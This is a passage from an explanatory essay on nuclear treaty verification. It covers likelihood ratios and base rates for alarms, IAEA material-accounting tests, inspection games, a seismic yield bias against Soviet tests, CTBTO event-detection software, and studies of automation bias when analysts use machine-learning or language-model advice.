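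Stronger evidence brings the two governments closer together. A second alarm with independent errors would take them to 99.9 and 90 per cent.

### What an anomaly score leaves out

These calculations require a likelihood ratio, which an anomaly score doesn't provide. A model trained only on ordinary satellite images can show how rarely an innocent site would look this unusual, but not how often a violating site would.

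Suppose that only 1 per cent of innocent pairs of images score above 0.94. If 95 per cent of violations score that high, the likelihood ratio is 95. If violators hide their work so well that only 2 per cent of violations score that high, the ratio is 2, and a high score is very weak evidence of cheating. If they take such care to look ordinary that only 0.5 per cent do, the ratio is one half, and a high score is evidence of innocence.

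O'Neill found the same gap in several statistical studies of treaty verification. The studies calculated how probable the evidence would be if the state were innocent, and inferred guilt when that probability was low. He pointed out that this inference works only if the evidence would be reasonably probable under a violation, and about equally probable whatever form the evidence took.

Analysts therefore have to model what cheating would look like. They might use past violations, staged ones, or an engineer's knowledge of what a secret plant would need. None of these is easy. Seismologists have recordings of many real nuclear explosions, but O'Neill noted that the countries responsible were not trying to hide them. A realistic estimate would also need a physical model of the concealment method.

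A classifier trained on examples of violations avoids this gap, but its scores are easy to misread. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of violating and innocent sites gives a new site a score of 0.95. In tests on similarly balanced data, 95 per cent of sites with that score were violators. Because violating and innocent sites were equally common in those data, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. For one of the 10,000 sites in the worked example, the same score would mean a 0.9 per cent chance of a violation.

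Alarms can also differ greatly in strength. In the earlier satellite example, alarms at the 0.5 threshold have an overall likelihood ratio of 9, but the ratio is about 59 for scores above 0.9 and only about 3 for scores between 0.5 and 0.9. An accuser should report the ratio for the score it saw.

### How nuclear inspectors set error rates

The IAEA has dealt with this kind of statistical problem for decades in material accounting, which compares the amount of nuclear material a plant should hold according to its records with the amount measured. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because all measurements contain errors, so the agency checks whether it is larger than those errors can explain.

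The test starts from the hypothesis that nothing is missing. Statisticians estimate how much the difference would vary through measurement error alone, expressed as a standard deviation. They then set limits around zero, typically two or three standard deviations on each side, and call a result outside them "statistically significant". According to the IAEA glossary, they choose the false-alarm probability before the test and generally keep it small, for example 1 per cent, to limit the number of false anomalies to investigate.

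The probability of detection depends on how much material is missing. Suppose a plant has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms of plutonium. If the agency tests only for losses and accepts a 1 per cent false-alarm probability, the limit is about 4.65 kilograms. The test will detect a loss of 4 kilograms only about 37 per cent of the time, but a loss of 8 kilograms about 95 per cent of the time. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb.

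For the 8-kilogram loss, this test has the same error rates as the classifier in the worked example, but the agency would find them much easier to defend because they follow from measurement errors it can study and a violation whose size it specified in advance. They are still vulnerable to a clever cheat, who might try what the glossary calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), removing material in the hope that measurement uncertainty will hide the loss.

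Inspectors also cannot measure everything, so they calculate how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable probability of missing the violation, and D is the smallest number of items a cheat would have to tamper with to get the amount they want. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, someone who wants 8 kilograms must empty at least four. The agency commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection, which in this store would mean checking 6, 16 or 44 containers. The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an emptied container when they measure it. If they sometimes fail, the chance of detection is lower.

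A significant result in material accounting does not show how likely cheating is, because most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm probability is 1 per cent. If 5 plants in 10,000 were missing 8 kilograms, only 4.5 per cent of alarms would be right, as before. The glossary treats significant differences between an operator's figures and an inspector's as signs of possible diversion that need further investigation, and the arithmetic does not support a much stronger conclusion.

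Designers of new monitoring equipment sometimes accept higher error rates. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) set targets of a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 10 per cent missed-alarm rate for detecting that only five of six reactors were running. Those targets give a likelihood ratio of 18, which might be enough to justify sending an inspector to the site but would be weak support for an allegation of noncompliance.

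Simple tests also have a diplomatic advantage over machine learning. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* used a standard statistical measure of the difference between two sets of readings. It acknowledged that machine learning might detect anomalies better, but suggested that the simpler measure could be easier to negotiate into a treaty.

### When states respond to inspection

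So far the base rate has been a fixed number, as it might be for a disease, but states decide whether to cheat and can take the inspectors into account. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, to analyse inspection, because a party with something to hide can manipulate the data that inspectors see.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a simple inspection game for arms control, drawing on a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Morton Canty. An inspector chooses whether to verify, and a state chooses whether to comply. The inspector loses e from a false alarm, a from detected cheating and a larger amount, c, from undetected cheating. The state gains if it cheats undetected, but it is penalized if caught and suffers a smaller loss from a false alarm.

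If the state always complied, verification could produce nothing except false alarms, and the inspector would do better to stop. The state would then have a reason to cheat, which would give the inspector a reason to start verifying again. Provided the test is good enough to make cheating unattractive under verification, the model has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, with fixed probabilities, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In that equilibrium:

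odds of cheating = e / (c − a) × false-positive rate / sensitivity

The last fraction is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, so the two cancel when we multiply by the likelihood ratio to find the odds of cheating after an alarm. Those odds are therefore e / (c − a), the loss from a false alarm divided by the benefit of catching a cheat, regardless of how accurate the test is.

Suppose that the benefit of catching a cheat is 21 times the harm of a false alarm. With the classifier from the worked example, the base rate of cheating settles at about 5 in 10,000, and about 4.5 per cent of alarms are correct. If engineers then cut the false-positive rate to a tenth of its previous value, cheating falls to about 5 in 100,000, but the share of alarms that are correct stays the same. Anyone who judged the new classifier by that share would conclude that it was no better, even though it had reduced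 cheating.

In O'Neill's model, a better test can make an alarm less convincing. He was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to give unambiguous evidence. In his numerical example, an improved test raises sensitivity from 30 to 76 per cent and cuts the false-positive rate from 20 to 10 per cent. Cheating falls from 53 to 12 per cent, but the observer's confidence that an alarm means cheating also falls, from 63 to 50 per cent, because the observer now has less reason to expect cheating in the first place. The observer is still better off, because there is less cheating and the absence of an alarm is much more reassuring.

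These numbers come from invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but they show why a government should not assume that alarms from a more accurate model are more likely to be correct. If the monitored state knows about the model, a base rate of cheating estimated before the model was introduced may be out of date.

An equilibrium with occasional cheating is a poor result for a treaty, and Avenhaus shows how an inspector might avoid it. The inspector commits to verifying every time and announces the false-alarm rate it will accept. If that rate is high enough, the inspector misses so few violations that the state does better by complying. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), by Avenhaus and Akira Okada, applies the same idea to inspections with several stages. If the commitment works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. The inspector must still follow up those alarms, because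 the state complies only as long as it expects the inspector to do so.

Officials and political scientists have often criticised such models for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

The practical difficulty is more serious. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, say that nobody has used their procedure for choosing a false-alarm rate in practice, because it requires knowing what each outcome is worth to both sides. They also describe a dispute at the IAEA over whether the probability of detection, a purely technical measure, could guide inspections of states with different incentives to cheat. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that the administrators who tried this were "looking for a technical solution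 of a political problem".

### Can anyone know the base rate?

A sceptic could object that the base rate of cheating by states is unknowable, because few violations have been confirmed and the most successful are missing from the record. One state's circumstances may also be a poor guide to another's. An accused government could add that assigning it a high prior probability of cheating condemns it for its reputation.

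When the IAEA plans inspections, its staff work out the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire material for a weapon. The IAEA glossary specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of them. Leaving out intentions is sensible for an organisation that has to treat its members even-handedly and would have great difficulty publishing estimates of how likely each one is to cheat.

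An accuser can publish the likelihood ratio with a table showing the probability of cheating for a range of priors, so that other governments can find the row closest to their own view. O'Neill similarly plots the probability of a correct accusation against that of a false one at every possible threshold. Two observers can accept the same curve even if they disagree about how likely the state is to be cheating.

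| Probability of a violation before the alarm | After one alarm | After two alarms with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 49 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 91 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

The same calculation shows that a government needs a prior of at least 1 in 6 to be 95 per cent confident of cheating after one alarm. After two alarms with independent errors, a prior of about 1 in 475 is enough. Governments that cannot agree on an exact prior might still agree on whether it is above or below one of these figures.

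This answers the objection well when the evidence is strong, because even quite sceptical governments end up fairly confident. After a single alarm, the results range from 4.5 to 91 per cent, so the charge rests mostly on what each government already believed, and publishing the range makes that clear. The accuser must also leave the alarm out of the prior to avoid counting it twice. The whole table depends on the likelihood ratio of 95, which may be wrong if the accuser measured the classifier's error rates outside the accused country.

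## Do error rates measured in testing hold in the country being accused?

Suppose the inspectorate tested its classifier in countries that cooperate with inspectors, and it caught 95 per cent of violations and flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites. That gives a likelihood ratio of 95. In the accused country, factories look different and the authorities hide what they can. The classifier catches only 60 per cent of violations there and flags 5 per cent of innocent sites, so the ratio is 12. A government that put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent before the alarm should now put it at 57 per cent, but would put it at 91 per cent if it trusted the published error rates.

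Error rates can differ between testing and the accused country because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. A company whose model fails in a new market can collect examples there and retrain it, but an accuser usually can't, because the examples it needs are the secret sites it is looking for.

### Too few violations to test on

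Confirmed treaty violations are so rare that even a perfect test result proves little about a classifier's true sensitivity. A classifier that flags all ten violations in a test has a measured sensitivity of 100 per cent, but one that catches only 74 per cent of violations would also flag all ten about one time in 20.

The false-positive rate has to be lower than the miss rate, so it takes even more data to measure. The earlier 10,000-site example required a rate of 1 in 40,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier reaches that rate, a developer would need to test it on about 120,000 innocent cases without one false alarm, far more cases than there are nuclear sites in the world.

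Developers make up for missing data with simulations, staged violations and data from cooperative facilities. European inspectors largely avoid distribution shift by training a separate small classifier for each camera, but they can do this only because the plant's operator lets them install the camera. A model trained on past violations learns only from those that somebody detected, so it may be worst at finding violations that are concealed successfully.

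An accuser can check a classifier's false-positive rate in the accused country, but it has no similarly easy way to check sensitivity there. To estimate the false-positive rate, it could run the classifier on several thousand ordinary sites in that country, such as cement works and barracks. Nearly all of them will be uninvolved in any violation, so the share it flags should be close to the local false-positive rate for sites of that kind.

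### How validation goes wrong

Developers normally withhold a random part of their data, train a model on the rest and measure its errors on the withheld part. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of four US national laboratories, explains why this test often fails in nonproliferation work. The data are sparse, the errors in them are not random, and the withheld part may lack the complications of real cases. If a collection holds 50 images of one plant, a random split will put some in each part, and the model can score well by recognising the plant. Withholding every image from one country would be a harder and more relevant test.

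The laboratory authors also warn that information from the test data can leak into development. This can happen without dishonesty when a team tests a model, adjusts it, tests it again on the same data and keeps the version with the best score. Suppose the team tries 20 versions on 100 test cases, and each version would be right 80 per cent of the time in the field. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 87 per cent by luck alone. Teams with few examples are especially likely to reuse them.

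Noise can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the task stays the same. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a model that classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. When the researchers raised the noise level from 0.05 to 0.25, the model's accuracy fell from 84 to 25 per cent. The accuracy of a version designed to withstand noise fell from 88 to 41 per cent. Every percentage in their results is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test set had only about 32 spectrograms.

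Software that highlights which parts of an image influenced a model can show the features experts expect even when the model has misidentified the image. For these spectrograms, experts expected to see vertical stripes highlighted. Anderson and colleagues report that a model trained on everyday photographs sometimes produced that pattern while classifying the spectrograms as "curtains".

They recommend monitoring models after deployment as well, for example by watching for changes in the distribution of scores. This can show that the data have changed, but somebody still has to investigate the new alarms to find out how many are wrong.

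### What analysts in Vienna reject and add

The CTBTO has better field evidence than most inspectorates because its analysts correct the output of its software every day. The software issues three lists of possible events, one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Analysts review the last list, delete false events, add missed ones and publish the result as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 587,407 events from the first of three automatic lists, covering 2013 to 2023, with the events that analysts later accepted. More than 58 per cent had no match. The first list is the fastest and roughest, but about 56 per cent of the events in the last list between July 2018 and July 2019 were also missing from the reviewed bulletin,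 although some were real events too small to qualify.

Most of the false events are coincidences. The older software, called Global Association, looks for signals at several stations that could have come from one source, and ignores the stations that detected nothing. An analyst would ask why a sensitive station nearby had detected nothing. When Cohen and colleagues added measures of these missing detections to a simple classifier, the share of false events it could reject while keeping 95 per cent of the real ones rose from 30 to 59 per cent. They tested it on data from a later year than the training data, which is a better guide to future performance than a random split.

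Analysts also add many events. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, estimate that about 17 per cent of events in the final bulletin come from scanning, in which analysts look for events missing from the automatic list, partly with software that suggests candidates. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) reports that only about 60 per cent of the final events began as automatic ones, which would mean that analysts add a much larger share. The figures probably differ because the events were counted differently. Most of the events found by scanning have magnitudes below 4, and the disputed 2020 event in China was also small.

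### What NET-VISA changed

NET-VISA is the CTBTO's machine-learning replacement for Global Association. Stuart Russell and Nimar Arora developed it at the University of California, Berkeley. It models how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and location, and how often stations report noise. It uses Bayes' rule to search for the set of events that best explains both the signals detected and the absence of signals at other stations. It learns many of the probabilities from bulletins that analysts have corrected.

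*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) cited an early assessment in which NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the older software. That result held up fairly well in use. From July 2018 to July 2019, the older software's list contained about 70 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin and NET-VISA's contained 86 per cent, so NET-VISA missed roughly 55 per cent fewer. This comparison slightly favours NET-VISA, because analysts were already using its suggestions when they compiled the bulletin. Of the events NET-VISA listed, 53 per cent had no match in the bulletin, hardly better than before.

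The effect on the analysts' finished work was smaller. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues), CTBTO staff compared periods of 1,200 days before and after January 2018, when analysts began using NET-VISA to look for missed events. Analysts confirmed 4.6 per cent more events in the later period, or about seven more a day. They had presumably already been finding many of the events that the older software missed.

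NET-VISA has been a supplementary tool, but the member states' technical working group has approved its list as the new starting point for analysts' review, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

These figures mostly describe earthquakes. Since 1998 the only confirmed nuclear tests have been North Korea's six, and the CTBTO's software detected all of them. North Korea announced its tests and did not try to hide them. In the presentation *Trustworthy AI Systems*, Tomuta, the CTBTO's head of software applications, lists as a risk that natural events dominate the training data. Tomuta proposes model design and targeted tests to make sure the software doesn't miss man-made events.

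Earthquakes cluster along known faults, so a model can become more accurate on average by giving less weight to apparent events elsewhere. A state could then test a weapon in a quiet region and expect the software to discard the signal. NET-VISA takes past seismicity into account but gives every place on Earth some probability of an event. For North Korea's 2013 test, the location contributed only −12.7 to an overall score of 821.5. Location would probably matter more for a small explosion that few stations detected. Cohen and colleagues left location out of their final classifier because a cheating state could exploit it, although including it might have improved the test results.

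### Sixty-six million simulated tests

Some violations are so hard to observe that developers have no real examples of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Nuclear-armed states largely take this to mean any explosive experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under that reading, they may still compress plutonium with explosives if the reaction dies out, and they do this underground in steel vessels. A forbidden test in the same vessel could release the energy of a few kilograms of TNT or less, far too little for the CTBTO's sensors to detect.

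*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that inspectors visit the site a month to a year after the test and measure the gamma rays coming through the vessel's wall. Fission leaves radioactive products that emit gamma rays at known energies. In principle, the more fission products there are relative to the remaining plutonium, the larger the explosion was. But the inspectors would not know how much plutonium the state had used, how thick the shielding was or exactly when the test took place, and each of these affects the measurement.

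The researchers therefore simulated 66 million measurements, varying the yield and the unknown conditions. For each, they calculated up to 82 ratios between fission-product signals and a plutonium signal. They trained a model, built from many small decision trees, to estimate the yield or determine whether it exceeded a limit. When the limit was 1 kilogram of TNT, the model classified yields within 100 grams of the limit with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Its yield estimates were off by 12.4 per cent on average.

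Errors were more common near some other limits. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the classifier wrongly flagged 13 per cent of permitted 9-kilogram tests and missed 2 per cent of forbidden 13-kilogram ones. If a test could only be one of these two sizes, an alarm would be only about 7.5 times as likely for a forbidden test as for a permitted one.

The simulations were also less varied than their number suggests. They covered 1.32 million combinations of physical conditions, each simulated with five measurement times and ten samples of random noise, but only two shapes of plutonium, six wall thicknesses and one composition of weapons-grade plutonium. To guard against leakage between the training and test data, the researchers kept the ten noisy copies of each measurement in the same set. Measurements with almost the same yield and otherwise identical conditions could still end up in different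 sets.

The researchers also tested a form of distribution shift by training models on a narrow range of conditions and testing them on a wider one. The models performed worst in this combination, and their yield estimates diverged severely outside the training range. The researchers recommend training on broad ranges, which is a sensible precaution when the simulation includes a condition but its real value is unknown. Broader training does not address conditions the simulation leaves out or errors in its physics, because the same code produced the training and test data. A real vessel might hold equipment or debris from earlier experiments, and a host state might add radioactive material to confuse the measurement. The researchers do not expect experimental data from such tests to be readily available.

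The usual interpretation of the ban depends on whether the chain reaction sustained itself, which the gamma rays do not directly reveal. *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests*, a 2025 conference abstract by the same team, reported 97 per cent accuracy at telling permitted tests from forbidden ones, using thousands of simulated measurements, and left robustness to later work. The 2026 study used far more simulations and makes the narrower claim that a model can estimate yield. It suggests that a treaty limit on yield might be easier to verify than the present rule.

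### The 150-kiloton limit

In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they were observing the limit. American officials had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, using a formula that American scientists had fitted mainly to explosions in Nevada.

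The basic formula was:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that scientists estimate from explosions of known yield. These were American tests, mostly in Nevada, and some French tests in the Sahara, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. An explosion there therefore had a larger magnitude at distant stations than an equal one in Nevada. If the difference, or bias, is d, the correct formula for Semipalatinsk is:

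m = a + d + b log Y

An analyst who uses the Nevada formula leaves out d and calculates a yield Y′ that is too high:

log Y′ = (m − a) / b = log Y + d / b

Y′ / Y = 10^(d/b)

With a bias of 0.35 and b = 0.75, the ratio of estimated to actual yield is 10^0.467, or about 2.9. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have appeared to be about 440 kilotons. More seismic stations would not have corrected this, because the error pushed every estimate upwards.

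### How large was the bias?

American seismologists had evidence of the bias by the early 1970s. One way to measure it was to compare yields calculated from surface waves with yields calculated from waves that pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the crust and mostly avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada, so they give similar yields for explosions of the same size at both sites. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions both ways. With the Nevada formula, the interior waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. Measurements of heat flow and wave speeds were also evidence of hotter rock under Nevada.

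The US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defence analyst, considered this far too small and wrote that officials had never explained the choice. They favoured about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Their formula for Nevada can be used to calculate the yield that each correction implied for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, about the size of the largest ones after 1976.

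| Bias correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Critics of the Soviet Union objected to the same decision for the opposite reason. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, turning apparent 300-kiloton violations into legal tests. It added that within a year the Soviet Union again appeared to be testing at about twice the limit. The magnitudes of Soviet tests did rise after 1976. But political convenience would not make the correction wrong, and several kinds of measurement unrelated to Soviet compliance supported it.

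The Reagan administration nevertheless charged in 1984 that some Soviet tests were likely violations. In its 1987 report to Congress, it still called a number of them "a likely violation of legal obligations under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty".

### What the official reviews found

Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and officials raised it several times. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put roughly as many American tests above the limit. Random error could explain both results, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure slightly higher. The office reported that statistical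 studies found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of roughly 155 to 195 kilotons for the largest recent Soviet tests, even with a correction of 0.45. The average was 175, with a random error of 5 to 10 kilotons. Taken alone, those numbers would look like statistically significant evidence of cheating. But an additional bias of only 0.05 would lower the average to about 150 kilotons, and the methods for measuring the bias could not reliably rule out a difference that small. They concluded that the excess did not necessarily mean the Soviets had cheated.

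The best remedy was to measure an explosion at the Soviet site directly. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Seismologists could then calculate d for that explosion from this independent yield and the magnitude at distant stations, instead of inferring it from geology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

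The yield formula was an ordinary statistical model with two main constants, not machine learning, but it failed in the same way a classifier does under distribution shift. Scientists fitted it in one setting, and officials used it in another where the temperature of the deep rock, which the formula did not include, was different. Testing it on more explosions in Nevada, where seismic methods could estimate yields to within a factor of about 1.3, would not have exposed the problem.

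The seismologists' error was mostly a single number with a physical explanation, and they could use surface waves to estimate it independently. Users of a neural network might lack these advantages. A network trained on plants in Europe and North America may have no constant error to correct, and its errors could differ from site to site. Even the seismic correction was specific to each site, as Evernden and Marsh found a bias of about 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the other Soviet test site, where using the Semipalatinsk figure would have made yields look about 25 per cent too small.

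## Do analysts catch the machine's errors or adopt them?

Treaty bodies respond to worries about machine error by promising that a person will decide. The IAEA, for example, reserves safeguards conclusions for its own staff. Human review protects an accused state only if the people reviewing a model's output notice its errors.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own, makes it harder for analysts to catch the machine's errors. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting the label "new building" for a patch of snow. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as a real building in an image that raised no alarm. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In treaty work, errors of commission can lead to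 false charges, while errors of omission and algorithm aversion can let violations pass.

### Searching with a fallible assistant

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has studied these errors with safeguards in mind. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments in which people recruited online looked for a letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. In four of them, a blue box marked the shape that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves, without a model, so that they could control how often the advice was wrong and in what way.

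Without any boxes, 37 people judged 80 per cent of the images correctly and found 74 per cent of the Ts. In the next experiment, 208 people had boxes that were right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. Even the worst boxes helped, raising the share of images that people judged correctly to 87 per cent. The middle of the range looked like this:

| How often the model was right | Images people judged correctly | False alarms people recognised | Missed targets people found |
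|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 91 per cent | 94 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 93 per cent | 97 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 96 per cent | 89 per cent | 52 per cent |

People easily recognised most of the model's false alarms, because they only had to look inside the box. They were much worse at finding Ts that the model had missed, and worse at this than people who had no model. The missed Ts were no harder to see than the others, so people probably searched less carefully when no box appeared.

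An analyst who searches unflagged images less carefully is a weaker check on the model. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of violations, and an analyst working alone would catch 74 per cent. If the analyst searched the unflagged images as carefully as when working alone, the two together would miss 2.6 per cent of violations. If the analyst found only 52 per cent of what the model missed, the two would miss 4.8 per cent. That is less than half the rate either would miss alone, but nearly twice the rate an inspectorate would calculate if it assumed the model had no effect on the analyst.

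The figures for the most accurate models are rough, because each person using the 90 per cent model saw only four errors of each type. In the three later experiments, which included almost 1,200 less experienced online workers, people found 19 to 51 per cent of the targets the model had missed, depending on the conditions. They did not consistently get worse as the model became more accurate. The evidence that people overlook targets the model missed is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more likely to overlook errors when errors are rare.

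The participants also had little reason to try hard. They earned two dollars each, and the researchers excluded 21 people from the first experiment, mostly for clicking at random.

### Does expertise help?

For a more realistic test, the Sandia team used photographs of real structures and asked people to find the curved cooling towers common at nuclear power stations. The simulated model was right 80 per cent of the time. As Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, novices were less accurate with wrong advice from the model than with no advice. A small group of the laboratory's nuclear fuel experts did better with correct advice than with none, and no worse with wrong advice.

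Other research also suggests that studies of online workers exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their work.

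Radiologists are an important exception. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
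|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The mammogram results probably differ from the cooling-tower results because the advice is harder for an expert to check. A nuclear engineer can see at a glance whether a box contains a cooling tower, but rating a mammogram is often a matter of degree, and a confident suggestion can sway the rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI.

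An imagery analyst can quickly tell snow from a building, so expertise should protect well against such false alarms. Judging whether the building looks like an enrichment plant is closer to the radiologists' problem. Gastelum and colleagues add that safeguards experts may behave more like novices when they meet unfamiliar technology. That could easily happen with a secret plant, especially one designed to look like something else.

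### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use advice in a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

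Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 for those with a moderate amount, and 16 for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group's higher rate as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

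Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, against 18 per cent for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

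Military training may explain this difference, but the study cannot prove it. The comparison controlled for skill at the task and knowledge of AI, but not for the cadets' choice of a military career or the three years between the public's survey and theirs.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers appear to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Counting this way would give almost exactly the 516 trials reported for the cadets. It would also mean that a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as rejecting good advice.

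The design could not measure omissions, because nobody had a chance to overlook an aircraft that the machine had failed to flag.

### Working with language models

Language models can influence an analyst earlier and less visibly than a box marking a detected object on an image, because they help choose which documents to read and how to compare the data.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on a real treaty dispute. Its 30 participants received 50 news articles, about two-thirds of them related to the April 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Western governments said that Syrian aircraft had dropped the gas, while Syria and Russia said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of it. Part of the design compared participants who had a language-model tool with those who did not.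 The tool answered questions, summarised articles and highlighted names and places.

Under time pressure, participants with the tool wrote better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to experts' estimates. They did not become more confident in their sources. The study was small, one of its authors worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha, and agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of truth in a disputed case. The study was also designed to measure the tool's benefits, so it is weak evidence about how analysts would handle the tool's mistakes.

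Experts can readily accept a model's suggestions about method. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Herdağdelen and colleagues gave expert data analysts AI agents with randomly assigned preferences. The analysts followed those preferences in 86 per cent of choices, such as what to measure and which population to study. They would have made some of the same choices anyway, and several methods may have been reasonable. But in treaty monitoring, a similar choice, such as which months of satellite images to treat as normal, can determine whether a site looks suspicious.

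Doctors sometimes appear to make the opposite mistake and leave a model's good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 brought no significant improvement, even though the model did well by itself.

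In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who had not. This suggests that professionals do not simply copy what a model gives them, but it does not show that they would have noticed a serious error.

### How one score becomes two findings

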